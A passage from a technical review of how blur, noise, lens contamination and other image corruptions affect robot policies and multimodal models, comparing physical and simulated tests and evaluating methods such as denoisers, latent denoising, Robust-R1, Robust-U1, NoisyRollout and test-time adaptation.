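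Defences also take time. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues' restoration program takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image. A SALT update increases the time for a SmolVLA prediction from 135 to 559 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. In *LIBERO-MOR*, increasing the delay before TBD-VLA's actions lowered its success rate from 65.0% to 42.5%, so the delay from a slow defence could offset some of its benefit.

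### Tests on physical robots

Fu and colleagues tested three policies for a two-armed robot on four tasks: picking up and placing objects, throwing a small basketball, pouring water, and packing a doll into a box. They added noise and blur with software, and put oil or a plastic cover on the camera lens. Each policy had ten trials per task and setting. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the published changes.

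| Condition | Trials per policy | pi-0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 83% | 58% | 60% |
| Software noise, severities 2 to 4 | 120 | 21% | 8% | 33% |
| Software blur, severities 3 to 5 | 120 | 57% | 23% | 47% |
| Oil on the lens | 40 | 63% | 35% | 50% |
| Plastic on the lens | 40 | 53% | 20% | 48% |

Pi-0.5 completes more tasks than StableVLA with blur, oil or plastic, and StableVLA is ahead only with noise. The five-point difference with plastic could easily be chance, because with 40 trials a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about eight points. StableVLA loses fewer points under corruption, which is the only support for the paper's claim that it surpasses pi-0.5 under both synthetic and physical corruption, but its success rate without corruption is 23 points lower.

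Lee and colleagues tested SmolVLA on three tasks, with 20 trials per task in each condition. They added blur and fog to both cameras' images with software, darkened the scene by switching off the room lights, or obstructed the overhead camera with a mesh. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 20, without and with SALT. The clean trials used only the unmodified policy.

| Condition | Two toys into cups | Block into drawer | Stacking |
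|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Software blur | 2 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Software fog | 0 → 0 | 3 → 9 | 0 → 0 |
| Lights off | 1 → 3 | 9 → 14 | 0 → 0 |
| Mesh over the overhead camera | 1 → 5 | 5 → 8 | 0 → 1 |

SALT raised the total under the four disruptions from 21 to 47 successes in 240 trials. The average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Darkness almost completely stopped the unmodified policy from placing the toys but had no clear effect on the drawer task. The mesh caused many failures even though the wrist camera remained clear, so a clear second camera does not guarantee success.

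### How well simulation predicts real failures

Lee and colleagues used the same software to add blur and fog in simulation and on the robot. The simulation results correctly indicated that both would seriously harm SmolVLA's performance, but greatly underestimated the harm. In simulation, SmolVLA kept 35% of its clean success rate with Gaussian blur and 64% with fog. On the robot, it succeeded in 30 of 60 trials with clean images, but in only 2 of 60 with blur (7% of the clean rate) and 3 of 60 with fog (10%).

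Pi-0.5 also lost more on a physical robot than in simulation. Gaussian noise lowered its success rate from 90% to 87% in simulation tests by Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues, while noise lowered it from 83% to 21% in physical tests by Fu and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and training, and perhaps different noise strengths. The losses may be smaller in simulation because LIBERO's familiar object positions let a policy succeed with less visual detail. Physical tasks may also leave less room for error, since SmolVLA completed only half of its trials even with clean images.

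Simulation was somewhat better at ranking policies. Of the three policies Fu and colleagues tested, VLA-Adapter did worst under corruption both in simulation and on the robot. But StableVLA, which did slightly better than pi-0.5 in simulation, did worse than it on the robot in every condition except noise.

These comparisons show whether software corruption has the same effect in simulated and real scenes, but not whether it imitates a real camera fault, because neither study made a software copy of its oil, plastic or mesh. To test this, researchers could photograph a scene through a dirty lens, adjust a software filter until it makes clean images look like those photographs, and run the robot with each. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 40% would take nearly 400 trials per condition, about ten times as many as each policy had with oil on the lens.

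## Training and test-time methods that improve robustness

Restoring camera images before a robot policy uses them improved performance in some tests and hurt it in others. For models that answer questions, developers can also change the vision encoder, the visual tokens or the language model's reasoning, or adjust the model while it is in use. Many of these methods also raise accuracy on clean images, so a gain on corrupted images doesn't by itself show that a model has become less sensitive to corruption.

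### Denoisers in front of the model

A denoiser estimates the clean version of a corrupted image. It needs no access to the multimodal model's weights, so it also works with commercial models.

Latif and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers*, trained a separate denoiser for each of 18 corruption types. They trained each network on pairs of corrupted and clean images to reduce the mean squared difference between its output and the clean image. Training all 18 took about 72 hours. With the best of three network designs, the restored images differed from the clean ones by about 8 brightness levels out of 255 for Gaussian noise, motion blur and JPEG compression, 15 for fog and rain, and 29 for elastic distortion (calculated from the published quality scores). To undo elastic distortion, the network has to reverse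 the displacement of each pixel.

Cleaning elastically distorted images caused Gemini 2.0 Flash the largest drop in accuracy of any model in the study, but cleaning images corrupted by rain helped it. The questions were also garbled, and a separate program corrected their wording. Three of the five models, including Gemini, did best when the question was corrected and the image was left uncleaned. The other two, Janus-Pro and Idefics2, did best with both corrections. People answered roughly 80% of the corrupted questions correctly, so some of the models' errors were probably unavoidable.

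Denoisers can remove real detail because of what training rewards. If $y$ is the corrupted image and $x$ the clean one, the output with the lowest expected squared error is

$$\hat{x}(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y],$$

the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$. If a smudged digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, the best output by this measure is a blend of the two. A faint crack in a photograph of a pipe will fade if most marks like it in the training data were noise. Generative restorers avoid the blend by producing one plausible version, which looks sharper but may be wrong.

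A set of specialised denoisers also needs a way to choose between them. Latif and colleagues trained a classifier, presumably to make this choice. If the right denoiser raised accuracy by 3 points and a wrong one lowered it by 5, denoising would help on average only if the choice were right more than 5/8 of the time. No single denoiser is the right choice for a photograph with several defects.

In *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran R-Bench images through four existing restoration programs before giving them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model scored 0.551 with a program meant for all kinds of damage, 0.546 with a denoiser, 0.537 with a dehazer and 0.458 with a deblurrer. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.620 for a "standard" model without restoration but doesn't name the model. If it is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all four programs made the answers worse. The deblurrer's low score is plausible, since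 sharpening a noisy picture also sharpens the noise.

### Training the encoder on corrupted images

Instead of repairing the image, developers can train the encoder to produce the same vectors in spite of the damage. If $f_0$ is the original encoder, $f_\theta$ the copy in training and $c(x)$ a corrupted version of image $x$, they can minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\,\big\|f_\theta(c(x)) - f_0(x)\big\|^2.$$

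The new encoder is trained to map randomly corrupted images to the original encoder's vectors for the clean versions, so existing class-name vectors and projectors should still work with it. It takes no longer to run than the original. Some adversarially trained encoders, such as FARE, use the same targets but train on the worst small perturbation of each image instead of a random corruption. Malik and colleagues found that the resulting robustness doesn't transfer well to noise and blur.

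Training on a particular corruption can greatly improve robustness to that corruption, as it did with LAION-C's mosaics and stickers. But if the encoder learns to produce identical vectors for blurred and sharp pictures, the language model can't detect the blur and warn the user. And if the blur has destroyed details that the sharp picture's vector encodes, the encoder can match that vector only by guessing them.

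Training the language model on corrupted images while the encoder stays frozen is even riskier. When *Robust-R1* tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model's R-Bench score fell from 0.485 to 0.447, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the most heavily corrupted images fell from 57% to 48%. Its captions also got worse, perhaps because the training answers were short.

### Latent denoising

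*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) damages the visual tokens during training and leaves the pixels alone. The encoder stays frozen while the projector and language model learn from ordinary image questions. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Estimate which patches matter most from the encoder's attention or, for Qwen models, from the visual vectors themselves.
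2. Add noise to 10% of the tokens, mostly important ones, by replacing token $z$ with $(1-\tau)z + \tau\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\tau$ a random number of up to 0.15.
3. Replace another 2%, mostly unimportant ones, with a blank marker.
4. Take the language model's vectors at a middle layer and have a small extra network recover the clean encoder vectors for the damaged tokens.

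Important patches get the milder treatment because the language model reads tokens in order and can't use later patches to fill in an earlier one. The training loss rewards recovered vectors that are close to the clean ones, keep the same similarities to one another, and remain distinguishable from those of other patches. Developers remove the extra network after training, so it adds no computation when the model answers.

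The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks, with the corruptions at severity 5. The averages are calculated from the published results and leave out MME, which uses a different scale. The comparison models were trained the same way but without latent denoising.

| Images | LLaVA-1.5: ordinary training | With latent denoising | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: ordinary training | With latent denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
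| Clean | 52.5 | 53.4 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| Noise | 45.9 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 52.0 |
| Blur | 43.8 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| Weather | 48.3 | 50.8 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| Digital | 47.2 | 49.5 | 59.3 | 62.5 |

The gains are consistent but small compared with the damage. With ordinary training, the Qwen model loses almost 27 points to noise. Latent denoising recovers 2.9 of those points and also adds 1.8 points on clean images. The effect is clearer for LLaVA-1.5, which loses 6.6 points to noise with ordinary training and 5.2 with latent denoising.

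The gains also seem to depend on using the full method. In a version of the experiment that used less compute, accuracy on clean GQA images was 63.3% with ordinary training and 64.2% with the full method. It was 63.3% with only the closeness part of the loss, and 63.0% when the damaged patches were chosen at random.

### Robust-R1

Robust-R1 fine-tunes Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write an explanation before it answers. The explanation covers which degradations the model detects, how strong they are, what they obscure, and what the undamaged scene probably contains. The training data contains 10,000 questions about photographs. Software damaged each photograph with a random mixture of 16 degradation types, including lens flare, compression, darkness and graffiti, and GPT-4o then wrote the explanations.

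GPT-4o had the correct answer when it wrote the explanations, so they would have supported that answer even if the corruption had hidden the evidence for it. Some explanations may therefore have taught the model trained on them to describe details that were not visible in the image.

A quarter of the data went into ordinary fine-tuning and the rest into reinforcement learning, with the encoder and projector frozen. The reinforcement method, GRPO, samples several replies to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score has two parts. One compares the length of the reply with a target that grows with the severity of the damage. The other compares each degradation $i$ that the model names with each true degradation $j$:

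$$r_{\text{deg}} = \sum_{i,j} \begin{cases} 1 - |s_i - s_j^*| & \text{if the types match,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the stated strength and $s_j^*$ the true one. Taken literally, this formula punishes thoroughness. For an image with three degradations, a perfect diagnosis has three matching pairs and six mismatched ones, for a score of −3, while naming nothing scores 0. The training software may count differently, since the reward did make the model's diagnoses more accurate.

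Neither part of the score depends on whether the answer is correct, so training on it can improve answers only indirectly. The R-Bench score rose from 0.485 for the original model to 0.489 after fine-tuning and 0.502 after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions with the strongest damage, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 61.0%, a gain of about six questions out of 164.

Three other benchmarks, MMMB, MMStar and RealWorldQA, allow a comparison with clean images. Robust-R1 adds an average of 1.8 points on clean images and 1.4 on the most heavily degraded ones, so the drop from clean to degraded images grows slightly, from 5.6 to 5.9 points. This contradicts the paper's claim of a "markedly smaller performance drop". The training seems to have improved the model's answers in general.

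Correctly identifying how an image was corrupted also doesn't restore the information that was lost. Tang and colleagues give Robust-R1 a dark, compressed street photograph and ask which way a car is heading. The model's output describes the compression and darkness and how they make the direction hard to see, but then gives the wrong direction. Tang and colleagues chose this example to promote a rival method, but it illustrates the problem well.

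### Robust-U1

Robust-U1 builds on BAGEL, a model that can generate images as well as answer questions about them. It first draws a restored version of the corrupted picture, then answers from both versions. Training has three stages:

1. BAGEL learns restoration from 750,000 pairs of clean and corrupted ImageNet-C images.
2. Reinforcement learning refines the restored images. One reward, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. The other is $e^{-5(1-\text{sim})}$, where sim is the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the restored and clean images.
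3. The model practises answering questions with the corrupted and restored pictures side by side, using Robust-R1's explanations.

The first stage took 1,920 GPU-hours, and the other two took a combined 224. The table shows how each part of the training affects the R-Bench score.

| Training | R-Bench |
|---|---|
| None (BAGEL) | 0.577 |
| Restoration, first stage only | 0.597 |
| Explanations only | 0.620 |
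| Restoration with reinforcement learning | 0.662 |
| All three stages | 0.740 |

Making the images look cleaner contributed little alone. The first stage cut the typical error in the restored images from about 49 brightness levels to 23 but raised the score by only two points. Reinforcement learning then cut the error to about 21 levels and raised the score by another 6.5 points. Tang and colleagues also cite a gain of about 13 points from reinforcement learning, but that comparison seems to include the third stage.

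About 70% of the total gain comes from captions, whose average score rises from 0.45 to 0.80. Accuracy rises by 6 points on multiple-choice questions and by 8 on open questions. A language model grades the captions partly on completeness, so a model that learned to write fuller descriptions would score higher even if its image recognition had not improved. Comparing caption scores on clean images before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from style.

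On MMMB, MMStar and RealWorldQA, which don't involve captions, Robust-U1 beats BAGEL by an average of 2.7 points on clean images and 4.4 on the most degraded ones. The average drop from clean to most degraded images is 5.2 points for BAGEL and 3.4 for Robust-U1. Most of that improvement is on MMMB and MMStar. On RealWorldQA, the drop only shrinks from 5.6 points to 5.4.

The restored image can also mislead the model. Tang and colleagues describe restorations that turn a blurry circle into a face, a red car blue, and an unreadable number plate into a sharp one with invented characters. The model can still compare the restored image with the corrupted one, whereas a denoiser placed in front of a model normally replaces the corrupted image. But the model could easily rely on the sharp number plate over the blurred one, and training on correct answers may not cover such cases.

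With restoration, each answer takes 55 seconds, compared with 1.8 for a standard model. If the system restores only images that look corrupted, the average falls to 24.6 seconds and the R-Bench score to 0.708. Restoring clean images raises the score by less than half a point, so skipping them makes almost no difference.

### NoisyRollout

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyRollout*, use distorted images for a different purpose, to make reinforcement learning on visual maths problems more effective. Their version of GRPO samples 12 replies per problem, six from the clean image and six from a copy with Gaussian noise. A reply earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If $r_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, its influence on training is

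$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all 12 replies.

If the model solves a problem correctly in all 12 replies to the clean image, every reply earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. When noise is added to the image, the model may misread a side of a triangle as 3 instead of 8 in some replies, so the rewards differ. Training updates the model as if it had written every reply in response to the clean image, so it learns that "3" is a bad reading of a clearly printed 8. The noise becomes weaker as training goes on. The method takes no more computation than ordinary GRPO.

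For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 53.3% before training, 57.2% with ordinary GRPO and 59.2% with NoisyRollout. NoisyRollout's advantage over GRPO was 2.0 points in this comparison, but 1.2 to 1.8 points in repeats with three other random orderings of the data. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the advantage was 0.8 points. All of these benchmarks use ordinary images, so the gains are evidence of better reasoning and fewer misreadings, but not of robustness to noise or blur.

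Liu and colleagues' failed experiments are useful to anyone training models on corrupted images. Slightly too much noise reduced accuracy on the geometry test set from 54.9% to 39.6%, and a little more made training break down. Cropping and rotation also failed, because they removed information that the problems needed. When the model generated a reply from a noisy image, they also tried updating it on that same image, which is the obvious way to train for robustness. This did not meaningfully improve on ordinary GRPO in their tests.

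### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation uses only unlabelled images to adjust a model while it is in use. For CLIP-style encoders, one approach corrects the statistics of the image vectors. Another adjusts a few weights, usually the vectors of the text prompt or the scales and offsets that the encoder applies between layers.

The simplified model of zero-shot errors from earlier shows how correcting the statistics works. There, corruption turns an image's vector $v$ into $u = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)m$, which pulls every image towards the same point $m$. If $\bar{u}$ is the average vector of a batch of corrupted images, and $\bar{v}_{\text{clean}}$ an average stored beforehand from clean images, the corrected vector is

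$$\hat{v} = \frac{u - \bar{u}}{\alpha} + \bar{v}_{\text{clean}} = v - \bar{v}_{\text{batch}} + \bar{v}_{\text{clean}},$$

where $\bar{v}_{\text{batch}}$ is the average that the same batch would have had without corruption. In a large and varied batch, the two averages are nearly equal, and the correction restores $v$.

The correction works worst on a batch of one image. The image is then its own average, so the correction maps every image to the same vector and removes all information about its content. With 16 varied images, the error is about a quarter of the normal spread between images. Variety matters as much as batch size, because correcting a batch of 100 dog images removes the features dogs share, which the classifier needs to recognize them.

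Mixed corruption causes another error. Suppose blur pulls half of a batch towards $m_1$ and darkness pulls the other half towards $m_2$. The correction then leaves the blurred images with an offset of

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\,(m_1 - m_2),$$

and the dark ones with the opposite offset. At $\alpha = 1/3$, the offset is as large as the whole distance between the two points. A fixed camera in steady fog therefore suits this method far better than a service that receives unrelated photographs from many users.

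Methods that adjust weights often minimise entropy, a measure of how unsure the predictions are. With two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds of the first class and $p$ its probability. The entropy $H$ then has the slope

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p),$$

so each step pushes $z$ further from zero, on whichever side it already lies. With one image, the model just becomes surer of its existing answer. With a batch, the images share weights, so clear cases can pull doubtful ones to the right side.

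A model that adapts by lowering the entropy of its predictions can also reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label. With two classes that are equally common and equally easy to recognise, and a single shared offset as the only thing that can change, the correct offset is stable only if it makes the model at least about 82% confident in its answers. Below that, lowering the entropy drives the offset away from the correct value until the model predicts only one class. Confidence tends to be lowest under heavy corruption, where adaptation would be most useful.

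Test-time prompt tuning adapts the prompt to a single image. It takes many random crops of the image and adjusts the prompt until the model's average prediction across them is confident. However, if the photograph is blurred, every crop is blurred too, so the model may predict the same wrong answer for all of them.

Results for multimodal language models are mixed so far. Piórczyński and colleagues' correction of the vector statistics helped a scene classifier far more than the models' own answers. Adapting weights also takes time, which made SALT's predictions slower.

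### Unfamiliar corruptions, real photographs and stronger models

The table compares the methods that have scores on both clean and corrupted images. The scores for latent denoising come from the ten benchmarks above, and those for the other two methods come from MMMB, MMStar and RealWorldQA, so drops in score are comparable only within a row.

| Method and base model | Gain on clean images | Gain on corrupted images | Drop before | Drop after |
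|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent denoising, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Latent denoising, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 3.0 | 19.9 | 18.8 |
| Robust-R1, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Robust-U1, BAGEL | 2.7 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

Latent denoising has the strongest evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, because it is trained on corrupted tokens but tested on corrupted pixels. Robust-U1 learned restoration from ImageNet-C, so results on that benchmark can't show how it handles unfamiliar corruptions. Robust-U1 and Robust-R1 were also both trained on software-generated corruptions that seem similar to those in their tests. A fairer test would leave all weather effects out of training and then use snow and fog for evaluation.

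Few results cover real photographs. On VizWiz, a set of pictures taken by blind people, latent denoising raised scores by 0.8 points for LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP encoder, 3.4 points with a SigLIP encoder, and 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Those pictures have no clean versions for comparison, so the gains may again reflect a better model overall rather than greater robustness. R-Bench contains real photographs of altered scenes, but the published Robust-R1 and Robust-U1 scores combine results on those photographs with results on images corrupted by software.

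Using a better base model often improves accuracy on corrupted images more than robustness training does. On the most degraded images from MMMB, MMStar and RealWorldQA, Robust-R1 averages 62.7%, compared with 61.3% for the model it started from. BAGEL, a larger model with no robustness training, averages 67.1%. Replacing LLaVA-1.5 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B raises the score on weather corruptions by 18 points, while latent denoising adds 2.5. On noise, however, the newer model is only about 3 points better, and latent denoising adds almost as much.

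The experiments used multimodal models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how much these methods would help current ones. In VLM-RobustBench, recent open models lost an average of only two to four points when general images were corrupted. Robust-U1 removed about a third of BAGEL's drop. The same share of a three-point drop would be one point, and answers would take 30 times as long. The methods could help more where strong models still lose a lot, such as on charts with shifted colours and product-label photographs with several flaws, but none of the experiments tested them on either.
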